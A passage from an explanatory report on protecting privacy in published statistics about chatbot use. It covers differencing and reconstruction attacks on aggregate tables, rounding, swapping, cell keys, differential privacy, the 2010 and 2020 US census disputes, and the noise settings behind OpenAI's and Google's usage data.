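Even a perfectly audited table can expose someone when readers compare it with another. The fictional company's table shows 68 conversations about bankruptcy on all plans. Suppose the company also publishes a version that excludes a small plan sold only to teachers, and this version shows 67. Both figures are far above the minimum count of 10, but subtracting one from the other, which statisticians call differencing, isolates a single teacher's conversation.

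If both versions divide the figure by region, subtracting cell by cell gives the teacher's region. If the company later publishes both by age group, another subtraction gives the teacher's age group. Colleagues may then be able to guess who the teacher is.

The company could apply its minimum count to differences too. It would count the conversations that are in one published group but not in the other, and withhold one of the tables if there were fewer than 10. This works for a pair of tables, but readers can also combine several. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, imagines a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. With invented staff numbers, the published totals might be:

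| Total | Firms included | Employees |
|---|---|---:|
| North Bend | Its brewery and its bottler | 20 |
| South Bend | Its brewery and its bottler | 25 |
| Brewing | Both breweries | 32 |
| Bottling | Both bottlers | 13 |
| Publicly owned | North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler | 17 |

Each total covers two firms, but combining the totals reveals the size of one firm. The brewing and publicly owned totals together include North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting South Bend's total leaves 32 + 17 − 25 = 24, which is twice the number of employees at North Bend's brewery, so the brewery has 12. A chatbot company's plans, regions, languages and topics can overlap in the same way.

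### How publishers create overlaps by accident

Running totals are riskier to publish than separate monthly figures. Monthly figures cover different conversations, so subtracting one month from another isolates nobody. But a reader who has the totals for January to March and January to April can work out April, even if the company considered April alone too small to publish. In the first version of Signals, OpenAI published topics by American state for 2025. By October 2026, some Signals figures for the United States covered early 2025 to September 2026. If the counts were exact, readers could subtract an old version from a new one to isolate the months between them. OpenAI adds noise, so the result is uncertain.

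Revising categories also creates overlaps. If the company moves student loans from "Education" to "Bankruptcy advice" and republishes last year's table, the bankruptcy row grows by exactly the number of conversations about student loans, which may have been too few to publish. When a new model relabels everything, conversations move in both directions and the change in a row is harder to interpret, but the company cannot assume that this protects anyone. Deletions can reveal even more, because if the company recalculates an old table after a user asks it to delete their data, the two versions differ by that user's conversations.

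Custom queries are the hardest case because readers choose which figures overlap. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, describe a system that answers zero whenever a count is small. An intruder can still work out the number of people in one suburb by asking for the total across all suburbs and subtracting the total without that one. A publisher cannot foresee every such pair of queries, so statistical agencies have looked for ways to make the figures themselves slightly uncertain.

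### Rounding, swapping and cell keys

Random rounding to base 3, which New Zealand's statistical agency uses for census tables, replaces every count with a multiple of 3. Multiples of 3 stay the same. Any other count moves to the nearest multiple with probability 2/3 and to the next nearest with probability 1/3. So 68 becomes 69 two times in three and 66 otherwise, while 67 becomes 66 two times in three and 69 otherwise. If the company rounds the two bankruptcy figures independently, subtracting them gives 3 or 0 with probability 4/9 each and −3 with probability 1/9, so readers can no longer tell that the true difference is 1.

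If a company rounds afresh each time it publishes a table, readers can average the copies to estimate the true counts, because the rounded values of 68 average exactly 68. The company therefore has to store the first result and reuse it. Rounding each number independently can also reveal the true counts by chance. If two cells each contain 5 conversations and their total is 10, there is a 1 in 27 chance that the company will publish 3, 3 and 12. A published 3 can stand for at most 5 and a published 12 for at least 10, so readers can work out that the true counts are 5, 5 and 10.

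Record swapping, the method behind the Liberty Island exchange, changes the data before the agency makes any tables. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) uses "swapping variables" for the variables whose values are exchanged between records and "holding variables" for those left alone. The US Census Bureau has never published the full details of the swaps it made for the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses. The fictional company could swap the regions of an Island conversation about bankruptcy and a South conversation in the same language and on the same plan. If it builds every table from the altered file, the tables agree with each other and their totals add up. Differencing can still isolate a record, but readers cannot be sure that the record came from the region shown in the table.

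The cell-key method adds noise to each finished count. The Australian Bureau of Statistics developed it for TableBuilder, its online tool for making census tables, and Britain's Office for National Statistics used it alongside record swapping in the 2021 Census of England and Wales. A simplified version works as follows:

1. Give every record a random whole number from 0 to 99, called its key, and keep it.
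2. Add up the keys of all the records in a cell. The last two digits of the sum are the cell key.
3. Look up the noise for that cell key in a fixed table.
4. Add the noise to the true count and publish the result.

The lookup table might be:

| Cell key | 0–9 | 10–29 | 30–69 | 70–89 | 90–99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Noise | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

Suppose the keys of the 68 bankruptcy conversations add up to 3,412. The cell key is 12, the noise is −1, and the company publishes 67. The teacher's conversation has the key 35, so without it the sum is 3,377 and the cell key is 77. The noise is now +1, so the company publishes 68 for the remaining 67 conversations, which is more than it published for all 68.

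Any request that selects the same 68 conversations will return 67, no matter how the reader words it, so repeating the request does not reveal the true count. However, rows no longer add up exactly to their totals, because each total has its own noise.

In this example, a reader who knows the method can still tell that at least one conversation on the teachers' plan was about bankruptcy, because the published figures differ. If there had been no such conversations, the two groups would have been identical and so would their figures. The reader also knows that the noise never exceeds 2 in either direction, so the true number must be 1, 2 or 3, though cell keys hide which. For a sensitive topic and a recognisable group, the company should not publish both figures.

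### Averaging the noise away

An intruder can defeat cell keys by finding different groups whose true counts add up to the same number. If the 68 bankruptcy conversations are in ten languages, the intruder can divide the languages into two sets, ask for each set's count and add the answers. The true sum is always 68, but each division groups the conversations differently and so draws new noise. Ten languages allow 511 divisions. With the lookup table above, the average of 200 of these sums would typically be within about 0.1 of the true count.

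Asghar and Kaafar used this principle against the algorithm behind TableBuilder. They tested it on an invented dataset, because the real census data are sensitive, with noise of at most 2 in either direction. With 400 queries for each value, they recovered the exact counts for a column with more than 107 different values. They could also tell true zeros from small counts that the system had replaced with zero. When the size of the noise was secret, they could work it out first. For noise of up to 10, about 1,000 queries succeeded roughly nine times in ten. The attack requires no prior knowledge about anyone in the data. TableBuilder had no interface for automated queries, but they point out that an intruder could write a script to use the website.

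One remedy is to add more noise as the number of queries grows. A publisher of fixed tables has an easier option, which is to limit the total number of breakdowns of the data it releases.

A second attack relied on analysts being able to choose the groups they counted. Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak, let analysts query a confidential database and added noise to the answers. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) describes a successful attack on the system using a real dataset, carried out in a contest that Aircloak held to find weaknesses. According to *When the signal is in the noise* (2018), Cohen and Nissim used functions in the query language to select nearly random sets of users, asked how many in each set had a secret attribute, and treated each noisy answer as an equation. Solving the equations together recovered the attribute for every user.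 Aircloak then restricted the functions. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version in which analysts can no longer specify which people a count includes.

### Rebuilding records from tables

The attack on Diffix applied a result that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim published in 2003. Suppose a database records one secret fact about each of n people as a 0 or a 1, such as whether they have asked about bankruptcy. An intruder picks a random set of people, asks how many have a 1, and receives the true number plus noise. After many questions, the intruder looks for a list of zeros and ones that fits all the answers. Dinur and Nissim showed that if the noise is much smaller than √n, the intruder can find a list that is right for all but a small fraction of people.

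Badly wrong lists are easy to rule out when the noise is small. Suppose a database covers 10,000 people and a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 of them. In a random half of the database, the candidate's total will typically differ from the true total by about 16, because the errors do not cancel exactly. If the noise is never more than 2, a total that fits the answer can differ from the true one by at most 4, so a few questions are enough to rule the list out. To keep badly wrong lists plausible, the noise would have to be closer to √10,000, or 100. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) describes the general approach as solving a system of approximate linear equations for the secret values.

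A census office publishes so many overlapping tables that readers may be able to reconstruct individual records from them, even though they cannot ask about random sets of people. The US Census Bureau tested this on its own 2010 publications. The latest version of the study is Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025), *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*.

The bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of those sets, with about 5 billion independent statistics on race, ethnicity, sex and age. Many were for census blocks, the smallest areas, which can have a single resident. The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table lists the resident as white, another lists a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third lists the resident as not Hispanic. Combining the three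 tables gives a complete record of the resident's race, ethnicity, sex and age range, which no single table contained.

For larger blocks, the researchers wrote each published figure as an equation and had a program find a set of whole records that satisfied all the equations. They then calculated how much any two solutions for the same block could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, only one solution was possible in 70% of blocks, which had 97 million residents. An intruder can do this calculation with public data alone, and so can tell which blocks have only one solution.

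The published tables for a block of 16 residents in Jefferson County, Alabama, matched only one set of individual records. Twelve residents were Black and four were white, and the only man aged 67 to 69 was white. Anyone who knew his name, address and age could look up the race and ethnicity on his record.

The certainty applies to the file the bureau used to make its tables, which it had already altered by swapping. Of the reconstructed records, 91.9% matched people's original answers on all five characteristics (block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity), and 46.6% matched when exact age replaced the age band.

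The researchers then simulated an intruder with a file of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The intruder linked each person to a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and guessed that the person had that record's race and ethnicity. With commercial data from around 2010, the intruder made 166.1 million guesses and got 68.5 million right, or 41.2%. The commercial data were poor, with only 37% of the people in them matching census records on block, sex and age band. With accurate names, addresses and ages from the census itself, the intruder made 267.8 million guesses and got 208.5 million right, or 77.9%.

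### The dispute over the 2010 census

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, criticized earlier versions of these results because the bureau had not compared them with guessing. At the time, the bureau reported that 46.48% of reconstructed records matched a real person on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper filled simulated blocks with people drawn from the national population, picked ages and sexes at random, and found someone on the same block who matched both 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the bureau's figure.

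They also cited a test in which the bureau swapped half of all households and heavily altered other data, yet the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. They argued that the rate should have fallen much further if most matches had been genuine.

Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities to the records. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) argues that the bureau's procedure counted random matches as confirmed identifications. It adds that the bureau had checked the 2010 data for vulnerable people before swapping records and is unlikely to have missed such a simple reconstruction.

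The calculation of how far solutions can differ answers Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people on blocks with only one possible solution. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ between solutions if ages are grouped into bands. Abowd and colleagues addressed the objection about chance by adding two methods of guessing that ignore the reconstructed race and ethnicity. One always picks the most common combination on the block, and the other guesses each combination in proportion to how common it is there. The table shows how often each method was right about race and ethnicity. "Unusual residents" lived on a block with one possible solution, were the only people there of their sex and age band, and did not have the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity.

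| People and intruder's file | Reconstruction | Most common | In proportion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone, commercial file | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate file | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Unusual residents, commercial file | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Unusual residents, accurate file | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The critics were right that, across the whole population, guessing the most common answer works about as well as the reconstruction. With the commercial file, guessing works better. But it fails almost completely for unusual residents, whom the tables were supposed to protect. If the white man in Jefferson County had not filled in his form, the tables would not have included a man aged 67 to 69 to look up.

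Ruggles and Van Riper partly concede this. On blocks with fewer than ten people, random guessing matched age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the bureau matched all four characteristics just over 20% of the time. They explain the 20% by the published five-year age groups, since a random pick from five ages is right one time in five. That explanation assumes the tables had already revealed sex, race, ethnicity and age group. They also say that a reader can easily rearrange one of the tables into nearly perfect individual records, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone would bother. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that census facts are not very sensitive and are often available in voter rolls or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method could reveal whether a couple is same-sex or a child is adopted, but they have not tested it on those questions.

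Swapping protected some people. With the accurate file, the intruder found a record to link for only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million unusual residents, but those records were nearly always right. The bureau also tried new rates of swapping. When it swapped 5% of households, the reconstruction was right about unusual residents in the commercial file 98.2% of the time. At 50%, it was still right 76.4% of the time, even though most statistics had become far less accurate than under the noise system the bureau adopted for 2020. That system lowered the figure to about 22%, close to the result of guessing in proportion.

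*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points out that the share of records an intruder reconstructs is an absolute measure of risk, which differential privacy does not control. The average match rate is also the wrong test for a chatbot company, because guessing "coding" for everyone on Island will often be right. The relevant risk is that the tables let someone pick out the islander who asked about bankruptcy.

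The US Department of Commerce has since restricted how the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis can protect their statistics. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June. As quoted in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, it says the agencies must prefer coarser categories, may suppress figures only as a last resort, and may not use noise at all. According to Dwork, the ban includes swapping. The order does not bind AI companies, and the brewery example shows why they should not copy it, since every total in that example was already coarse.

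### When a fresh sample protects users

Anthropic argues that combining its studies is not an effective way to identify anyone, because each study has its own random sample and time window. This argument is strong for counts. Even if two studies each drew 250,000 conversations from the same window of 250 million, they would share only about 250. If one study found 68 conversations about bankruptcy, the other's count would typically differ by about a dozen by chance. Subtracting one count from the other would reveal nothing about a particular teacher. Sampling gives more uncertainty here than the cell-key table above, without requiring Anthropic to alter any figures.

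The argument is weaker for cluster descriptions. Someone who uses Claude every day may appear in both studies through different conversations, and an unusual detail repeated in two descriptions could link those conversations. Narrow studies also overlap more. If each draws one conversation in ten from the same small pool, a tenth of the conversations in the first will also be in the second.

Drawing a fresh sample for each study does not protect overlapping tables within a study. Anthropic uses one set of conversations for all of a study's facets, and OpenAI bases every series for a given month on the same 100,000 messages. Readers can therefore compare the tables as they would compare census tables.

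How much of the file someone could rebuild from the tables depends on how finely the publisher divides the data. Suppose a study has ten facets with ten possible answers each. Tables for every pair of facets would contain 4,500 counts, far too few to rebuild all 2.5 million answers in the 250,000 conversations. The 2010 census tables, by contrast, had about 16 independent statistics for each resident.

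The balance changes if the publisher repeats the tables inside every cluster. A cluster of 100 conversations is then like a census block. Tables for every pair of the other nine facets would give about 30 independent counts per conversation, nearly twice as many as the census. A minimum count would remove most of these cells, because the average cell would contain one conversation. So readers are unlikely to reconstruct the full set of records as long as the publisher enforces its minimum in every table. The more realistic danger is that they subtract one large cell from another to isolate an unusual conversation, then use other tables to learn its remaining answers.

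Longitudinal studies, which follow the same accounts over time, lose the protection of fresh samples. Suppose a company follows 5,000 accounts and reports each month how many have ever asked about divorce. In June the figure falls from 41 to 40 because one user has closed their account. A husband who knows that his wife was in the study and left that month now knows that she had asked about divorce. Anthropic says it would revisit its argument if it supported longitudinal research or ran several studies on one sample. It would be better to decide how to protect the figures before such a study begins, because the company cannot withdraw the first month's figures once people have copied them.

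If a company counts every conversation, its statistics have no sampling uncertainty, and anyone who knows that a colleague uses the chatbot also knows that the colleague is in the data. If one report covers the same period as another plus one extra day, subtracting the two reveals that day's counts. A dashboard that lets a business customer choose dates and departments could easily allow this, and an employer has both the motive and the staff list to use the result.

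### Light noise for tables with fixed labels

Random rounding suits a release with a few tables and no updates. Readers understand it easily, and the company needs no special software. For a regular series, the company has to keep the rounded figures and check that the totals do not reveal the original cell values.

Swapping is a poor choice for AI usage tables. What people ask a chatbot depends heavily on their language, country and work, so swapping these values would blur the differences that researchers want to study. Readers could not correct for the damage unless the company revealed how much it had swapped. Swapping a region in a table also leaves that region in a cluster's description.

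Cell keys are the best of the three for a fixed set of overlapping tables. They give the same group the same figure in every table, make subtracting one table from another unreliable, and change each count only slightly. The company should choose the tables itself, because a reader who can define groups freely can average the noise away. Readers can average away some of the noise in fixed tables too. If the company publishes counts of conversations about bankruptcy by region, age, plan and language, adding up each breakdown gives a separate estimate of the total. A company with dozens of overlapping tables therefore needs to set the noise for all of them together, as OpenAI does for the 24 breakdowns in the first version of Signals.

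Census agencies give each person's record a key. For a chatbot company, the nearest equivalent is a key for each account rather than each conversation. The shopkeeper in South had 20 of the region's 25 conversations about bankruptcy. Suppose the other five came from five people, and of the six, only the shopkeeper was on a certain plan. With conversation keys, the company might publish 26 conversations for all plans and 4 when that plan is excluded. Noise of at most 2 cannot hide a difference of about 20. If the company instead counts accounts and adds up their keys, the true figures are 6 and 5, and the noise can hide how many accounts make up the difference.

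Account keys also make it harder to average out the noise. With conversation keys, an intruder could request bankruptcy conversations with more than one message, then more than two, then more than three. Each request would exclude a few more of the shopkeeper's conversations and draw new noise, even though the people stayed the same. With account keys, the noise changes only when the set of people changes.

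If the company assigns keys to accounts, it also has to publish counts of accounts rather than conversations. Suppose the same six people had 25 conversations in October and 28 in November. The conversation counts for both months would have the same noise, so subtracting them would reveal an increase of exactly three. If researchers need to know how often people discuss a topic, the company can cap the number of conversations it counts from each account and add enough noise to hide an account that reaches the cap.

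## Applying differential privacy to tables with fixed categories

The limit of 2 on the noise in the cell-key example was arbitrary. Differential privacy lets a publisher calculate how much noise it needs once it has decided whose presence to hide and how much all its releases together may reveal about that person.

### The definition

Take two versions of the data that differ in only one unit of protection, such as one conversation or one account. Under differential privacy, any result the publisher might release must be nearly as likely with one version as with the other. In symbols, a randomised method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

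Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is zero and ε is 1, including a person's conversation can make any result at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as it would be without it. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that the data include a certain islander's conversation about bankruptcy. With ε = 1, the published table can lower that estimate to 27% at most or raise it to 73% at most, even if the neighbour knows everything else in the data. With ε = 2, the limits are 12% and 88%. If the neighbour's initial estimate were 1%, the table could raise it to at most 2.7% with ε = 1 or 6.9% with ε = 2.

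The δ term allows for rare failures. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a method that printed each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition.

### Noise for a cell of 3

The noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one unit can change the published figures. If the fictional company protects single conversations, the sensitivity of its nine inner cells is 1, because each conversation is counted in only one cell.

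The noise added to a single table is usually Laplace noise, for which the likelihood of an error x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. Suppose the sensitivity and ε are both 1, and the company publishes 5 for Island bankruptcy. If the true count is 3, the noise was 2, which has a likelihood proportional to e⁻². Without one of those conversations, the count would be 2 and the noise 3, which has a likelihood proportional to e⁻³. The published 5 is therefore e times as likely with the conversation as without it, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

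The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 × b, or 1.4 here, so the published figure would fall between 0 and 6 about 95% of the time. If the company instead protects accounts, and counts at most 10 conversations from each, the sensitivity is 10 and the standard deviation is 14. The figure would usually fall between −27 and 33, and readers could not tell whether anyone on Island had asked.

| Cell | True count | Typical error, protecting conversations | Typical error, protecting accounts |
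|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Island bankruptcy | 3 | 47% | 471% |
| North bankruptcy | 40 | 3.5% | 35% |
| North coding | 900 | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The cap also changes the counts before the company adds any noise. If the company keeps a random 10 of the South shopkeeper's 300 conversations, on average fewer than one will be about bankruptcy, and South's bankruptcy cell will fall from 25 to about 6. A cap of 300 would keep all of them, but the noise would then have a standard deviation of 424, and only the largest counts would be useful.

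### Spending a privacy budget

When a publisher releases several results from the same data, their ε values add up. This rule is called composition, and the total ε a publisher allows is its privacy budget. Suppose the company splits a budget of 1 equally between the two tables that exposed one teacher, with bankruptcy totals of 68 and 67. Each figure gets noise with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 4, which easily hides one teacher. With cell keys, two unequal figures proved that the groups differed. Here the company draws fresh noise for each figure, so the figures would probably differ even if the groups were identical.

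Composition also limits what an intruder can learn by averaging noisy copies of a count. Releasing ten copies, each at ε = 1, uses a privacy budget of 10. A company with a budget of 1 has to make the noise in each copy ten times larger or refuse the later requests.

When one conversation appears in many tables, the Laplace noise in each table has to grow in proportion to the number of tables. Gaussian noise, which follows the normal distribution, grows only with the square root of that number, so for 100 tables it increases tenfold instead of a hundredfold. However, Gaussian noise requires a δ above zero, because the ratio between an extreme result's probabilities under the two versions of the data can exceed any fixed limit.

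The company can process the noisy figures in any way without revealing more about anyone, provided it does not use the original data again. For example, it can round the figures, add them into totals or replace negative counts with zero. This property, called post-processing, does not guarantee that the figures stay accurate. If the company adds Laplace noise with a scale of 10 to an empty cell and replaces negative results with zero, the cell will show 5 conversations on average. A thousand such cells would add up to about 5,000 nonexistent conversations. A company that adjusts its figures can avoid misleading researchers by also releasing the unadjusted noisy figures.

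### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau is the best-known user of the method. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, the bureau decided in 2017 that its earlier methods would not protect the 2020 census against known attacks, chiefly reconstruction. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR story, adds that officials worried about faster computers and easier access to voter lists and commercial data.

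*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. The bureau first makes noisy counts, dividing its privacy budget among the questions and the levels of geography. It leaves a few figures exact, including state populations, which determine seats in Congress. A program then adjusts the noisy counts until none is negative and the totals agree, and writes a new file with one record for each person and housing unit. The bureau makes its tables from that file.

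In June 2021, the bureau announced an ε of 17.14 for the redistricting data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing units, 19.61 in total. An ε of 17.14 allows a result to be up to about 28 million times as likely with someone's record as without it, which is a very weak guarantee. But ε describes the worst case, in which an intruder combines every table and already knows everyone else's answers. In the bureau's simulated attack, the system still prevented most correct guesses about unusual residents. A large ε therefore doesn't prove that a release is unsafe, but the publisher has to rely on such tests instead of the guarantee.

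People who draw electoral districts complained about accuracy. Earlier methods had also introduced errors, but *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) points out that this was the first system to alter the total population of every kind of area smaller than a state. Districts with equal populations in the published data therefore probably have unequal populations in the confidential data. The paper cites earlier work in which about 5% of plans for the Louisiana state senate would have exceeded the permitted difference in population.

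Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, tested a demonstration version of the system on 2010 data. Precinct populations were off by about 1% on average, the errors did not always cancel out, and the system appeared to be biased against racially mixed areas. They suspected that the bureau had caused the bias by trying to count each area's largest racial group accurately. By contrast, *Census TopDown* (2022) used reconstructed Texas data and found that mapmakers could still balance district populations and carry out the analysis that the Voting Rights Act requires. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the system but failed, and states across the country drew their maps from the noisy figures.

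### The dispute over 2030

The bureau cannot use this system again while the Department of Commerce's ban on noise stands. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but gave no examples when asked. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that bureau officials defended the ban at a statistics conference in August. They argued that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a question of policy. Several people in the audience replied that choosing the level of accuracy may be a policy decision, but banning a method is a technical one. The officials also said that random subsampling and probabilistic rounding remain legal.

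The Census Bureau says in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) that it will release a demonstration product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and will not change the published 2020 data. The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. According to Jarosz and colleagues, it had less detail on race, no voting-age population, and figures for census blocks only in some areas. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find such data unusable. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the bureau itself has called 1980-style protection insufficient.

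The order has already delayed other data. On 4 August, the Census Bureau (2026) gave no release date for the one-year estimates from its American Community Survey, an annual survey of households. The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026) reports that businesses, charities and academic groups asked the commerce secretary to postpone the order. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports, based on notes from the August conference, that officials confirmed the bureau would withdraw entire datasets. The bureau expects no change to the release schedule for many other products.

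Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports that the administration has also proposed removing questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. Jarosz and colleagues say leaked planning documents give the ban on noise as a reason. A new president could revoke the order before 2030, but the bureau has to plan as if it will stay.

The complaint about accuracy is serious for a census because the law requires districts of nearly equal population. AI usage figures have no comparable legal role, and most come from samples whose errors are often larger than the noise added for privacy.

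### How much noise OpenAI adds

In the guide to the first version of Signals, OpenAI explains its method in enough detail for outsiders to estimate the noise. The unit of protection is one message. OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month and sets ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages sent in the period.

It makes 24 sets of figures from the sample, such as topics by age group. Each message falls into at most one cell of each set, and some sets exclude each other because no message comes from both India and the United States. OpenAI therefore assumes that a message can affect at most 21 cells. By its own list, the highest number is 20 for a message from India and 15 for one from the United States, so the assumption is slightly cautious. OpenAI also weights messages to correct for changes in its logging, and no weight exceeds 1.5. The sensitivity for Gaussian noise is the square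 root of the summed squares:

Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) = 6.87

To find the standard deviation σ of the noise, OpenAI solves the following condition, in which Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

OpenAI first relaxes ε and δ because most messages are not sampled. It replaces ε with ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s) and δ with δ′ = δ/s, where s is the share of messages sampled.

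The message volume is not in the guide, but Chatterji and colleagues reported about 2.6 billion consumer messages a day for June 2025, or 78 billion for the month. If N is that total, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The sampling rate s is 100,000 / 78 billion, or 1 in 780,000.
2. ε′ = ln(1 + 6.39 × 780,000) = 15.4.
3. δ′ = 780,000 / 78 billion = 0.00001.
4. The smallest σ that meets the condition is 0.354 × Δ, or about 2.4 messages per cell.

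This is an estimate, not a figure from OpenAI, but it changes little with the volume of messages. If only a tenth of the messages had been eligible for the sample, the noise would be 2.8.

Noise of 2.4 messages is small compared with the sampling error. A topic with a 10% share would have about 10,000 messages in the sample, and that number would vary by about 95 between random samples. OpenAI also rounds shares to three decimal places. In a table of all 100,000 messages, a step of 0.001 is 100 messages, so the noise would change a rounded share only about one time in fifty. The noise matters more in small cells, such as a topic with 10 messages in a state's table, where 2.4 is about a quarter of the count.

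Without the allowance for sampling, the same ε and δ would require noise of about 22 messages per cell, nine times as much. Nearly all of the formal protection therefore comes from sampling. Against someone who knows that a particular message is in the sample, the guarantee is only ε′ = 15.4, which allows a factor of about 5 million.

The noise still gives some protection in that case. Suppose an intruder knows every other sampled message, sees the noisy counts before rounding, and wants to know whether one more message is in the sample. If that message has the maximum weight and affects all 21 cells, the best possible guess would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the intruder saw only one of the tables, the best guess would be right about 62% of the time. Ordinary readers know far less than this intruder and don't know which messages OpenAI sampled, so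 the tables are probably very safe.

OpenAI's δ is larger than the usual advice, which is to keep δ well below 1/N. A δ one hundred times smaller would raise the noise only from 2.4 to 2.8 messages, so OpenAI could use one with little loss of accuracy.

### Messages and people

The guarantee in the guide covers messages, but an earlier version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* described the noise as hiding "any single individual (or small group)". An average user sent 26 messages a week, or about 110 a month, so by the same calculation the guarantee for all of that user's messages together is ln(1 + 110 × 6.39), or an ε of about 6.6 instead of 2. For someone who sent 100 messages a day, it is about 9.9. Both figures leave out the very small chance that the sample includes two messages from the same person. Both values also grow with each month a person keeps using ChatGPT.

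The average user had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of appearing in a month's sample, so the difference between the two guarantees has probably not harmed anyone. But a reader who saw ε = 2 beside the word "individual" would have overestimated the protection. The version 3.0 page (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) no longer has that sentence and refers readers to a data dictionary. The settings above are from version 1.0, and OpenAI may have changed them since.

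OpenAI has published more data. *From asking to doing* (August 2026) ranks 144 countries by messages per person, gives the share of multimedia messages for 126, and tracks the age of users in 111. Because each message comes from only one country, tables for 126 countries need not use more of the privacy budget than the tables for India did in the first version, but the noise is larger relative to the counts in small countries.

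OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) is a harder case. For one chart, OpenAI sampled 0.1% of the accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026 and followed their activity over time. That is a far higher sampling rate than one message in 780,000, and following accounts captures everything each person did. Neither post gives an ε or explains whether its figures share a privacy budget with the monthly tables. If they don't, someone who appears in both has a weaker privacy guarantee than either release provides alone.

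### Google's sealed version

The noise OpenAI adds to its tables protects users from people who read them, but OpenAI still holds the messages. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system that also limits what Google itself can see. Google uses the system to learn what people record with Recorder, a Pixel phone app that records, transcribes and summarises speech.

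If a phone's owner has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some of their transcripts and uploads them. The decryption key is inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that Google's staff cannot look into. A key service releases the key only to programs the phone approved in advance. One of these programs runs a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, which assigns each transcript to a topic such as "Reminders" or "Business meetings". Another counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise to the counts, and only the noisy counts leave the sealed environment. Google has published the code, so outsiders can check that the programs do what Google claims.

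The guarantee covers users, with ε = 1 for the topic chart that Lagzdin and Ramage show, and it holds whatever question the language model is asked. Even if a developer wrote a prompt to single out one person, the noise would hide the answer. A company can therefore change its questions without a new privacy review of each prompt. Privacy loss still adds up under composition, so twelve such charts from the same users would have a combined ε of 12.

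Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses, and so far the system only counts topics from a list and does not describe what people said. Google did not use it for ATLAS, its much larger study of chatbot use, which relies on minimum counts. But for a company that wants to publish a small table of sensitive topics, it offers the most complete protection among the systems described here, because users do not have to trust the company's staff with the text.

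### Choosing the unit and the budget

Differential privacy suits tables with fixed labels better than any other census technique. Its protection holds even if someone subtracts or averages published figures, and it doesn't depend on what a person's neighbours know. The publisher can also reveal the whole method. The strength of the guarantee depends on whether the privacy unit is the account and whether the privacy budget covers every release.

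A sampled release can protect accounts with surprisingly little added noise. Suppose OpenAI drew 100,000 accounts at random each month and took one message from each. Removing an account would then change the data by at most one message. The table applies OpenAI's formula to this design, assuming 700 million accounts (the number of weekly users in July 2025) and keeping the 21 cells and the weight cap of 1.5. In the account rows, δ is one divided by the number of accounts in the pool.

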